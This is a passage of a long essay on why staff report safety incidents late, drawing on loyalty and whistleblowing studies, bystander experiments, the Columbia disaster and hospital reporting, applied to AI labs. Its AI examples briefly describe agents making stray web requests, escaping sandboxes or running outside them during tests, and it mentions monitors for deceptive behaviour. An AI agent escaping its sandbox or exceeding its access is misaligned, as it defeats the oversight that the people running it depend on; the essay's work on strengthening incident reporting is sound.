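In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013), Waytz, Dungan and Young tested whether people become more willing to report someone after thinking about fairness rather than loyalty. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one experiment, 142 people wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. They then read about seven offences, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to fatally stabbing a shop owner. For each offence, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report a stranger, an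 acquaintance, a close friend and a family member.

The fairness group averaged 4.98 and the loyalty group 4.47, a standardised difference of 0.47. In a second version, the researchers told 151 people that the essays and the offences belonged to separate studies, so that they would be less likely to guess the purpose. The difference was 0.36. (The paper prints the same test statistic for both versions, and it doesn't fit the second. This looks like a copying error, since the averages do fit the reported effect.)

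The essays mattered most when the offender was close to the participant. In the first version, the fairness group scored 4.44 on willingness to report a family member and the loyalty group scored 3.56. For a stranger, the scores were 5.48 and 5.37, a difference that could easily be chance. We would expect this pattern if loyalty makes people less willing to report colleagues. But nobody wrote about a neutral topic, so the experiments can't show whether thinking about loyalty made people less willing to report or thinking about fairness made them more willing.

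Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall a time when they had reported someone they knew, or had chosen not to. Those who had reported someone said fairness influenced their decision more than loyalty (7.98 to 4.72 on a ten-point scale), while those who had kept quiet said loyalty mattered more (7.55 to 4.51). Some of those who kept quiet may have been afraid or indifferent, and cited loyalty because it was a more flattering explanation.

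The results so far measure what people say. In the last experiment, 157 people wrote an essay about fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then wrote out the numbers from one to thirty in words. The researchers showed them a previous worker's careless attempt at the same task and asked whether to block him from future studies and whether he had broken any rules. The fairness group again scored higher on these questions, by 0.37 standard deviations. The careless worker didn't exist, but only six participants voiced any suspicion about him or the purpose of the study.

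This is closer to a real report, but it takes very little nerve. The participants would never meet the worker, and one of the two questions was about their opinion of the rules rather than any action. When reporting takes more nerve, people's intentions can be a poor guide to what they will do. In an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange (2012), an experimenter asked students to help recruit others for an unethical study. Only 9.4% reported him, although nearly two-thirds of a separate group had predicted that they themselves would.

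Two later experiments found a weaker effect. *Conflicting Loyalties* (Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) used similar essays and asked participants to judge a fellow worker who had lied or skipped most of a task. The fairness group was slightly more willing to report him in both experiments (393 and 192 participants), but neither difference was statistically significant. Both differences were about half the size of the effect in the careless-worker experiment. The experiments weren't exact replications, but they suggest that the original figure is too high to apply generally.

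When participants believed the worker had done the task 24 hours earlier, the loyalty group was clearly less willing to report him than the fairness group (4.44 against 5.41). When they believed he had done it 12 months earlier, the two groups didn't differ significantly. If the same is true at work, loyalty may hold people back most just after an incident, when a report is most useful. But the experiment varied the age of the offence, not how long anyone waited to report it.

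### What federal employees did

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzes a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of these, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. In this group, 1,764 had told someone who could act on it, 1,312 had told nobody, and 601 had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or someone they didn't specify. The paper's main comparison excludes those 601 people, but their behavior is relevant to AI labs because a researcher who is loyal to her team might tell only her teammates.

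The researchers grouped the survey questions into 14 scales and tested how well each predicted reporting, holding the others constant. The odds of reporting were 12% lower for each extra point on the loyalty scale, which runs from 1 to 4, and 32% higher for each extra point on a scale of concern for others. About 57% of the people in the comparison had reported what they saw. Starting from that figure, one more point of loyalty would lower the chance of reporting to about 54%, and one more point of concern for others would raise it to about 64%.

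Loyalty had a fairly small association with what people did. Doubt about whether the matter was serious enough or whether they had enough proof had a larger one, with an odds ratio of 0.83 per point. Loyalty's association became only marginally significant when the analysis also accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Yet loyalty was the strongest of the 14 predictors when the survey asked the same employees what they would do in a hypothetical case. Hypothetical cases may therefore exaggerate how much loyalty affects real reports.

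The loyalty scale also mixes several motives. It measures how much people would worry about getting someone into trouble, harming the agency's reputation, damaging relations with co-workers and looking disloyal. The first three concern different loyalties, and the last is closer to fear. The scale of concern for others, which predicted more reporting, includes willingness to make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". This sounds a lot like loyalty to an organisation or its mission, and Dungan and colleagues acknowledge that the item is ambiguous. The employees also answered after they had decided whether to report, so some may have chosen answers that justified the decision. Most of what they had seen was waste, and only 4% of cases involved a danger to public health or safety.

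In a second study, 150 American workers answered questions about their own jobs, then said how likely they would be to report wrongdoing. Only loyalty and concern for others significantly predicted their answers about reporting. But when asked what would influence other people at their organisation, the workers ranked loyalty eleventh out of 14. If a lab asks its staff what stops colleagues from reporting, they could therefore mention retaliation often and loyalty rarely.

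### Hiding things for the company's sake

Organisational researchers call wrongdoing meant to benefit an employer "unethical pro-organisational behaviour". In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked employees whether they would do things like hide damaging information from the public to help their organisation. People who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do so, but only if they also believed strongly in repaying good treatment.

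The result fits delays in external notification much better than delays in internal reports, because an internal report goes to the security lead, who is part of the organisation the employee wants to protect. It also suggests that some staff who are treated well may hide problems in return, to protect the company's reputation. But Umphress and colleagues measured people's willingness to hide things, not what they had hidden.

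### When loyalty made people more honest

*Blind loyalty?* (Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, 2016) found that loyalty can reduce cheating, even when cheating would benefit the group. In the first experiment, 57 students sat in groups of three. Some groups discussed loyalty for ten minutes and signed a pledge of loyalty to one another, while others discussed globalisation. Each student then worked alone on number puzzles and reported a score, which earned money for the whole group. Of those who signed the pledge, 20% overstated their score, compared with 44% of the others. Two similar experiments found rates of 15% against 43% and 10% against 43%.

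Hildreth and colleagues argue that pledging loyalty brings ethics to mind. In one experiment, they gave students incomplete words to fill in, such as one that could become either "moral" or "viral". Two-thirds of those who had signed a loyalty pledge formed at least one ethical word, compared with a fifth of the others.

They also studied 89 fraternity members and 90 students in project groups. The more loyal members of both cheated less and said they would be more likely to report a hazing incident at a fraternity. This seems to contradict Waytz and colleagues, but their participants had to choose between loyalty and fairness, and the fraternity members did not. The fraternity questionnaire also counted people as loyal partly for expecting other members to deal with unethical behaviour in the group, so it is not very surprising that they said they would report hazing.

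The effect reversed under strong competition, when loyal people cheated more. Hildreth and colleagues explain that loyalty works as a general reminder to behave well until the group clearly needs something, when loyalty becomes a reason to get it. Some competition seems harmless, because the fraternities were already competing for $200 and $100 bonuses when their more loyal members cheated less.

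These results call for caution because in 2023 a Harvard inquiry concluded that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies it, but Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. According to The Harvard Crimson (2023), six researchers asked her co-authors on 138 papers whether she had helped to collect the data. Many Co-Authors, the website that publishes the answers, doesn't check them, so the answers can't establish that a paper is sound.

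None of this shows anything wrong with *Blind loyalty?* itself. Its sample sizes depended partly on the money and class credits available to Hildreth, which suggests he ran the experiments. The word puzzle does come from a 2012 paper by Gino, Bazerman and others that the journal retracted over fabricated data in a different experiment. Until an independent team repeats the pledge experiments, a lab shouldn't base a policy on them.

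### Is a report disloyal?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that loyalty helps organisations correct their mistakes. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. Loyalty makes them stay longer, and because they are not leaving, they have more reason to complain.

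This is a good argument for wanting loyal safety researchers, who could often find work at a rival lab, but a weaker one for expecting them to report incidents quickly. Hirschman was mainly comparing speaking up with leaving, while a researcher who notices a stray web request is choosing between reporting it and staying without saying anything. Hirschman accepted that some loyal members stay silent in the hope that things will soon improve.

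Philosophers have disagreed about whether whistleblowing is disloyal. Ronald Duska argued that it isn't, because a business exists to make money and so isn't the kind of group to which employees owe loyalty. Robert Larmer replied in 1992 that people can be loyal to an employer, but that loyalty means serving its real interests. He thought that acting immorally is never in anyone's real interests, so an employee can report wrongdoing out of loyalty.

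Larmer's premise is hard to accept in full, because companies sometimes profit from hiding things. But a weaker premise is enough to justify internal incident reports. The company plainly benefits if the security lead fixes the sandbox before the next run. Even the colleague who wrote the faulty settings, although he may not see it at first, will usually be better off if someone reports a harmless web request now than if the same settings let an agent into a stranger's servers next month.

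Reporting to outsiders creates a more serious conflict. Van Houwelingen and colleagues quote Sophie Zhang, who in 2020 accused Facebook of letting politicians misuse its platform. She felt "caught between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world". They argue that such a case need not involve fairness, because the employee is choosing between loyalty to a smaller group and loyalty to a larger one.

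### What is known about AI labs

Staff at AI companies often own shares in them, and Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares were worth nearly $2 million. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a scandal cut the price by 5%, which is a reason to keep quiet, but nobody has published evidence that owning shares makes anyone report late. This motive is self-interest rather than loyalty, but it would probably produce the same pattern as loyalty to the company, because telling the public about a web request might move the share price, while telling the security lead doesn't. Shares could also encourage early internal reports, because an employee would lose more if a small incident grew into a large one.

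There is better evidence that some staff care a lot about the mission. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote that its mission had been "central to our lives" and urged former colleagues to hold the company to it. People who have just lost their jobs have a reason to present themselves as loyal, but for these three, loyalty to the mission seems compatible with criticising the company. They also wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that many staff don't think the mission requires going as fast as possible.

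Anthropic has argued publicly that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. An employee who believes this could tell herself that a report that delays a release by two weeks makes the world less safe. It is conjecture that anyone has delayed a report for this reason. But if the finding about competition holds up, loyalty would do the most harm in situations like a race between labs, because everyone knows what the company needs.

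Loyalty within small teams of friends is also a plausible cause of delay, though again nobody has measured it in an AI lab. In *Punish or Protect?* (2020), Weidman, Sowden and colleagues found that people expected to protect friends and relatives who had done something wrong, and justified this by planning to deal with them privately. A team that quietly corrects a colleague's sandbox settings is doing something similar. Loyalty may also extend to friends of friends. *Can Loyalty Blind Us To Unethical Behavior?* describes 11 studies with 2,249 participants, in which people often supported a friend's friend accused of harassment, fraud or theft, however strong the evidence was. These are accusations of serious misconduct, so a colleague's typing error in a settings file should be much easier to report, provided staff don't see a report as an accusation.

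### Redirecting loyalty

Waytz and colleagues suggest describing whistleblowing as an act of "larger loyalty" to society, and in a New York Times article they also recommend emphasising fairness in mission statements and codes of ethics. They tested neither proposal, only the effect of short essays. An AI lab could similarly tell staff that reporting incidents serves its mission, but nobody has tested whether such a message produces more or faster reports.

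Van Houwelingen and colleagues came closest to testing the idea of a larger loyalty. Among people who had written about loyalty, those who tended to think abstractly were more willing to report the worker. The researchers think this is because abstract thinking draws attention to larger groups. In their survey of 355 people, identification with humanity helped explain this link only among those who valued loyalty highly. Across the whole sample, identifying with humanity barely correlated with approving of whistleblowing (0.06). In one experiment, a more distant view of the offence made people who had written about fairness less willing to report it. Posters about humanity could therefore fail to encourage reporting among much of the staff.

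The word "mission" is also ambiguous in a company that is trying to beat its rivals. A more specific message, such as "another team is using this sandbox tonight," might work better because it appeals to the researcher's loyalty to people she knows and gives her a reason to report today.

Leaders could report their own errors, so that reporting looks like something good colleagues do rather than a betrayal. The survey of trainee doctors in Japan gave weak evidence that seniors' example matters, and there is stronger evidence for a related practice. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) randomly assigned some managers to tell their teams about criticism they had themselves received. Psychological safety in those teams was higher a year later. The study didn't measure incident reporting, and leaders at a lab would have to admit errors that mattered,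 because trivial ones won't persuade many people.

A lab could also have someone outside the team investigate, so that the researcher would only have to pass on a log entry and wouldn't have to judge her friend. She might still feel that she had turned him in, especially if the investigators arrived without warning. To avoid this, the lab could let her tell him first and have them file the report together by the end of the day, with its promise not to punish honest mistakes covering them both. If an agent is still running outside the sandbox, she should report it without waiting for him. No trial has tested whether either proposal overcomes loyalty.

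Rotating the people who review test logs would give them less time to become friends with the teams they check. The best evidence comes from a laboratory game about bribery. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink compared fixed pairs of officials and would-be bribers with pairs that changed every round, and found significantly less bribery when the pairs changed. Bribery differs from friendship in a team, but both depend on people expecting to deal with each other again. However, a new reviewer knows less about what a model normally does, so she may miss incidents her predecessor would have recognised. Pairing her with a permanent reviewer would reduce this risk, but the permanent reviewer could still become friends with the teams.

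Weidman and colleagues tested one remedy that takes almost no effort. People were less inclined to protect a friend who had done something serious when they thought about the situation as an outsider would. A reporting form could ask, "Would you report this if a team you had never met had done it?" But the technique didn't help with minor offences, and a stray web request will usually look minor to the person who sees it.

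## When do workload, ownership and reporting lines cause the delay?

A researcher can report a sandbox escape three weeks late even if she knows it is an incident, trusts her company not to punish her and has no friend to protect. She may have no time that week, assume that another team has already reported it, or tell someone who has no power to act, all of which count as a lack of opportunity in COM-B.

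American hospital data suggest that staff leave some harm unreported even when they know what to report. The US health department's Office of Inspector General looked for harm in a sample of hospital patients and found that staff had reported an estimated 14% of the events (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). Hospital administrators thought that staff wouldn't have seen 62% of the events as reportable, but that another 25% were of kinds staff normally did report. Fear or lack of time could explain that 25%, but misunderstanding can't easily explain it. The administrators were partly guessing at other people's reasons, however.

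Practical obstacles are easy to overlook because reviews list them under several headings. Among barriers to reporting, Archer and colleagues counted 50 mentions of workload or competing priorities, 29 of the time a report takes, 28 of a complicated process, 27 of poor access to the system and 15 of a belief that reporting was someone else's responsibility. These add up to 149, slightly fewer than the 161 for fear, but they are split across three categories. The counts are still not a basis for ranking the causes, for the reasons given earlier.

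### Too busy to report

The clearest evidence on hurry comes from an experiment in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured traveller, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

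The percentages are rough because there were so few students. Darley and Batson suggested that some of those in a hurry didn't realize the man needed help, while others did but felt torn because the experimenter was waiting for them. A release deadline could affect an AI researcher in both ways. She might pay less attention to an odd web address, or notice it and decide that her team needs the test results before she stops to report it.

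There is some evidence of this pressure at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with the company's procedures told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which move so fast and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI said the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples. Staff also told Wired in August 2026 that competitive pressure was crowding out safety work, which fits the executives' reply, described earlier, that tests had to move as fast as possible. These accounts don't show that a deadline delayed any particular report. Too much data mainly lengthens the detection gap, but it can also lengthen the reporting gap if a researcher needs an hour to check what she saw and the next evaluation has already started.

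A long reporting form makes the shortage of time worse. *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* (Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 208 doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Nearly all of them (98.6%) knew that their hospital had a system for reporting medication errors, but 77.4% hadn't filed a report in the past year. Most said they had never been involved in an error, so many may have thought they had nothing to report. As reasons for not reporting, 31.3% cited the lack of any reply, 30.3% the length and complexity of the form, and 18.8% fear of punishment. Of the 470 people the researchers approached, 255 declined, some because they had no time, so the survey probably missed the busiest staff.

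### Everyone thinks someone else has reported it

At an AI lab, one team may run the sandbox, another the test and a third the model's training. A stray web request concerns all three, and each can reasonably think that one of the others has told the security lead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes Bibb Latané and John Darley's model, in which a bystander must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency and then decide that they are responsible for acting. Someone who recognizes an emergency may therefore still do nothing because they think acting is someone else's responsibility.

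In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested the idea on students in New York. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. One of the other speakers, whose voice was a recording, said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Some students believed they were the only person listening. Others thought one or four more people could hear, but could not find out what those people were doing.

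| Other listeners, as the student believed | Reported before the victim's microphone cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who felt solely responsible eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Personality tests didn't predict who would report quickly. The students also said that the presence of others had made no difference to them, so a lab that asks its staff why a report was late may never learn that the presence of others delayed it.

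More witnesses also mean more people who might report. If each of n people reports with probability P, regardless of what the others do, the chance that at least one of them reports is:

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for one person alone. But 45 seconds into the seizure, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a single listener and none from a group of five. In this experiment, then, extra witnesses harmed the victim mainly by delaying help.

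Later studies support the finding, with limits. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping, but less so in dangerous emergencies, which a line in a log rarely resembles. Unlike the students, colleagues at a lab can ask one another whether anybody has reported a problem, though people in a busy channel may not bother. In *Private E-mail Requests and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2002), Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam emailed a simple question either to one person or to several at once, and sole recipients replied more often and more helpfully.

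### Waiting for permission

Reporting promptly doesn't help much if the person who receives the report can't act on it. An on-call engineer may confirm at two in the morning that an agent has reached the internet, but need a director's approval to stop the test. She then has to decide whether to wake the director, and if she is unsure, she will probably wait until morning. Such uncertainty may have contributed to the decision at OpenAI on June 27 to let the hacking test continue.

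Secrecy can also cause delay. AI companies limit who may know about an unreleased model, partly to protect it from theft. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", under which only staff who had been admitted to a project could discuss it in shared offices. A researcher outside such a project can't easily find out whether the behaviour she saw was part of a planned test. A researcher inside the project may have to check whether the on-call engineer is allowed to hear the details. OpenAI dismissed staff after a leak investigation, which gives employees more reason to check.

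Lawyers may also have to approve what people write down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with hacked companies for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often run the response to a breach so that the company can keep its findings out of court, and may tell investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements. This protects the company in a lawsuit, but the engineers who have to fix the problem learn less. The interviews cover what happens after a company knows about a breach, so they apply most closely to how a lab escalates incidents and notifies outsiders. To keep the problem from spreading to first reports, a lab can let staff send them without legal review and have lawyers check only what goes outside the lab.

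### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. During launch, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA staff spotted the strike on film the next day and soon emailed a report to hundreds of colleagues, so the reporting gap was very short. Engineers then wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, because they couldn't tell from the launch film exactly where the foam had hit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three requests for these images, all of which failed.

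| Who asked | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the group that reviewed launch film, on January 17 | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida | Five days later, Hale asked the military to start planning. He called someone who wasn't the official contact and didn't have the mission management chair's permission |
| A manager at a NASA contractor, on January 21, because his staff were worried | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston | Austin phoned a military support office the same day, but said he was only gathering information |
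| The team analysing the damage, on January 21 | Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed the engineering department he belonged to | The next day, a manager there told him that the shuttle programme wasn't asking for outside help |

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard about the first two requests on January 22. She asked several managers, but not the team analysing the damage, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. The managers said they didn't know of one. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Rocha's colleagues took this as a final refusal of their own request, although the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's.

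Much of the problem was structural, since Hale and Austin were senior and willing to help but still failed. None of the three requests followed the official route, which ran from the engineers on duty for the mission to Ham's team and then to a particular officer in Mission Control. The damage team avoided that route largely because managers along it had taken little part in the team's work. Ham's team was supposed to meet every day but met only five times during the 16-day mission.

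Secrecy made things worse because nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph. When managers said that earlier pictures had been poor, they didn't know how good new ones could be.

The engineers also learned that NASA would ask for pictures only if the engineers had a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what this meant, most of them shrugged. They wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they had to show that the damage was bad to get them, and no change in their attitude would have solved that problem.

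Managers' attitudes mattered too. They had got used to foam hitting shuttles, much as NASA had got used to damaged seals before the Challenger accident. Ham said in a meeting that nobody could do much about damage during the flight. She also worried that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt experiments. A serious foam problem would have delayed the next mission, which she was due to help manage.

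Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but didn't send it. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day, a colleague in Mission Control offered to pursue the request through her own department. He declined because he thought managers wouldn't change their minds without definite data. Members of his team said they had feared ridicule. CBS News reports that Rocha later regretted not speaking up.

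As I read the evidence, structure and attitude can't be cleanly separated as causes. For example, a chain-of-command rule is structural, but people who defer to it when lives may be at stake do so partly because of their attitude.

 The third request shows this best, since Rocha had two more chances to press it and took neither.

Ham's team also had some reason to feel reassured. The engineers had concluded, using a tool designed for much smaller debris, that the damage didn't endanger the flight. They stressed the uncertainties to one manager on January 24, but he gave Ham's team only a short spoken summary, and the minutes of the meeting where he gave it didn't mention the foam.

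The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) warns against blaming individuals and then replacing or retraining them, because the conditions they worked under would remain. At NASA, those conditions included a shuttle budget that had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. An AI lab has fewer layers of management than NASA and usually more money. But it could easily repeat NASA's mistake over "mandatory need" by requiring an on-call engineer to prove that an agent is dangerous before she may pause it.

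### Shorter forms and replies

*Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals*, the South Australian study by Evans and colleagues described earlier, compared ten hospital units that received a package of changes with ten that didn't. The package included new ways to report, such as a one-page form and a call centre. Wards that received the package filed 60.3 more reports per 10,000 days of occupied beds than the comparison wards (95% confidence interval 23.8 to 96.8). For a full ward of 30 beds, that is about 66 extra reports a year. Emergency departments that received it filed 39.5 more reports per 10,000 visits than the comparison departments (17.0 to 62.0).

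Staff used the one-page form 1,005 times and the call centre 264 times, so a telephone line isn't necessarily easier than a short form. On the wards, nearly all the extra reports came from nurses. As with the feedback, the form's own effect is unknown. The study also counted reports but didn't measure how soon they arrived.

An emergency department in another hospital built its own reporting tool, and reports from its doctors rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012, according to *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*. These figures are weaker evidence than the Australian ones because the tool was part of a wider quality programme and the figures have no comparison group.

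A lab could limit the first report to what the person saw, when they saw it, and a link to the log. The security team can work out the severity and the cause later. This gives the team more work, because it will have to ask people for details that a longer form would have collected.

### Automated detection

Computers find many incidents that staff don't report, but they also raise a lot of false alarms. *Identifying Adverse Drug Events* (Jha et al., 1998) compared three ways of finding injuries caused by drugs at a Boston hospital: a program that searched patients' electronic records for warning signs, a review of their charts by trained staff, and voluntary reporting.

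| Method | Injuries found, out of 617 | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 398 (65%) | 55 hours |
| Computer program | 275 (45%) | 11 hours |
| Voluntary reports | 23 (4%) | 5 hours |

The program raised 2,620 alerts to find its 275 injuries, so about nine in ten alerts were false. Judging by the figures, the other two methods also missed about 20 of the 23 injuries that staff reported. A lab that installed monitors and stopped asking for reports would therefore miss some incidents that only people notice.

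People who get many false alarms learn to ignore alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of computerised prescribing and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. They were often right to, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an alert that matters. A lab can limit the problem by starting with rules a computer can check exactly, such as a list of approved addresses. Alerts about vaguer things, like deceptive behaviour, will probably be wrong more often.

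### One owner, with a deputy

The obvious remedy for diffusion of responsibility is to give one person the job. Thomas Moriarty tested something similar in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975) and found that a direct request from a stranger was enough to make people feel responsible. He staged thefts on a New York beach. When the owner of a radio had asked a nearby sunbather to watch it, 95% of sunbathers tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when the owner had only made small talk.

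Nobody has run a comparable trial of incident owners at an AI lab, and watching a radio for a few minutes is much easier than watching an inbox for a year. A single owner can also go on holiday or change jobs, like the engineer in the hypothetical case who no longer read the security channel. A rota that names one person at a time would help, especially if unanswered reports automatically went to a deputy after, say, 30 minutes.

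The lab should also tell staff to report an incident even if they think a colleague already has. Duplicates take seconds to merge.

### Letting anyone stop the work

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time. Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, adapted the idea in 2002. Staff who see something likely to harm a patient must report it at once and stop whatever could cause further harm. *Applying the Toyota Production System* (2007), by Cathie Furman and Robert Caplan, who worked at the hospital, says staff had filed 6,112 reports by August 2007. The hospital dealt with most of them within 24 hours, whereas reports had once taken three to 18 months to resolve.

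This evidence is unusual because it concerns speed, but it covers only what happened after staff made a report, and there was no comparison hospital. Furman and Caplan credit senior executives' support and a 24-hour hotline as well as the power to stop work, so the effect of that power alone is unknown.

The authority to stop work doesn't help people who don't see the danger. Every worker had that authority on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. On the evening of the explosion, a pressure test gave clear signs that the well wasn't sealed, but the people in charge explained the readings away and carried on.

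Stopping work for a false alarm should do less harm in a lab than in the middle of a hospital operation. Engineers can usually pause a test and repeat it, and they can resume training from a recently saved copy of the model. But idle computers are expensive, and a team that loses a weekend's work to a false alarm may resent whoever raised it. The lab could let anyone pause a test for an hour and require the incident owner to decide within that time whether to extend the pause.

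### A deadline from the first sighting

Most of the AI laws described earlier set a deadline for the company but none for the person who first saw the incident. European aviation law sets both. Under a 2014 regulation, pilots, controllers and other staff must report certain events within 72 hours of learning of them, and their employer must tell the authorities within 72 hours of learning of them itself. The longest lawful delay is therefore usually six days.

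A lab could set a shorter reporting deadline and record separately when an incident was first noticed and when it was reported. Managers could then see which teams took a long time to report. No study seems to have measured how much such a deadline speeds up reporting. It could also backfire, because an employee who has already missed the deadline has a reason to give a later date for noticing the incident or to say nothing. The lab would do better to use the dates to find what delays reports than to punish late reporters.

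### When the reports pile up

Each of these remedies should bring in more reports, and someone has to read them. Archer and colleagues note that encouraging staff to report everything can flood a system until nobody can investigate each report properly. If reports arrive at random at an average of λ a day, and one team handles them in turn at an average of μ a day, a standard formula for simple queues gives the average time until the team has dealt with one:

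average time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

If a triage team can handle ten reports a day and receives eight, each report will take half a day on average, including time in the queue. If the team receives nine and a half, each will take two days. An increase of less than 20% in reports makes the delay four times as long, and if more than ten arrive each day, the queue keeps growing. A campaign to encourage reporting could therefore lengthen triage by a week even if it gets incidents reported a day sooner.

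Penalties for failing to report can worsen an overload of reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts examined the rules that make banks report suspicious payments. If the fine for missing one is high enough, banks protect themselves by reporting anything doubtful, and officials can no longer pick out the cases that matter. A lab that disciplined staff for failing to report would give them the same incentive to report too much.

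The most direct remedy is to hire more people to triage reports, and according to the formula, a little spare capacity should shorten the delay considerably. The team can also handle reports by urgency instead of in order of arrival. A report that an agent may still be running outside its sandbox should go straight to someone who can stop the agent, while a report about a test that ended last week can wait until Monday.

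## Which remedy fits which cause, and have AI companies chosen well?

An AI lab that hears about incidents too late could train its staff, promise not to punish honest mistakes, shorten the reporting form or hire more people for triage. It probably can't do all of these at once. Behavioural scientists would advise it to find out why staff report late and choose a remedy for that cause. Safety engineers would advise it to choose the remedy that depends least on people doing the right thing. The two kinds of advice sometimes conflict, but a lab does best to combine them.

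Some organisations seem to choose remedies out of habit instead. *Reducing catheter-associated urinary tract infections* examined 11 prevention programmes. All 11 included education, and none changed the surroundings staff worked in.

### From the cause to the remedy

Michie and colleagues put COM-B at the centre of a larger scheme, the Behaviour Change Wheel. Around it they arranged nine types of intervention, which they had gathered from 19 earlier frameworks:

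- Education increases knowledge or understanding.
- Training teaches skills.
- Persuasion uses communication to stir feelings or prompt action.
- Incentivisation makes people expect a reward.
- Coercion makes them expect a punishment or cost.
- Restriction uses rules to limit the opportunity for a behaviour, or for others that compete with it.
- Environmental restructuring changes people's physical or social surroundings.
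- Modelling gives them an example to imitate.
- Enablement removes other barriers or gives people more means to act.

An outer ring holds seven kinds of policy, such as guidelines and legislation, that can support these interventions. The table below shows which interventions Michie and colleagues link to each part of COM-B. Its last column applies the links to an AI lab.

| What staff lack | Interventions that could supply it | Example in an AI lab |
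|---|---|---|
| Physical capability | Training, enablement | A form that works with a screen reader |
| Psychological capability | Education, training, enablement | Practice at sorting real log entries |
| Physical opportunity | Restriction, environmental restructuring, enablement | A one-line form, or time set aside after each test |
| Social opportunity | Restriction, environmental restructuring, enablement | A weekly meeting where teams discuss what they have reported |
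| Reflective motivation | Education, persuasion, incentivisation, coercion | A list of what recent reports changed |
| Automatic motivation | Persuasion, incentivisation, coercion, environmental restructuring, modelling, enablement | Senior researchers who report their own mistakes |

Neither education nor training appears in the rows for opportunity, because a course can't give a researcher more time or make somebody read the security channel. Education does appear under reflective motivation, because someone who thinks reporting is futile may change her mind if she learns what the last ten reports achieved.

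Michie and colleagues based these links on theory and discussion, not trials, and wrote that researchers still had to test whether the Wheel leads to better interventions. The Wheel also doesn't specify which of the linked interventions a lab should choose. For instance, it links coercion to motivation, so a lab could use it to justify fining people who report late.

In *Development of a multicomponent intervention to improve medication error reporting*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the Wheel to plan how to get staff in Chinese hospitals to report medication errors promptly. They chose education for staff who were unsure what counts as an error, practice on example cases for those with weak reporting skills, and a simpler electronic form to replace a slow one. They rejected coercion and restriction, which they thought likely to make staff more afraid.

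Guo and colleagues have produced a design but haven't yet tested whether it brings in more or faster reports. Their work also shows a weakness of the method, because they found barriers of every kind they looked for and kept seven of the nine types of intervention. That may suit a hospital that can afford all seven, but one that can afford only two still has to decide where to start.

### Ranking remedies by strength

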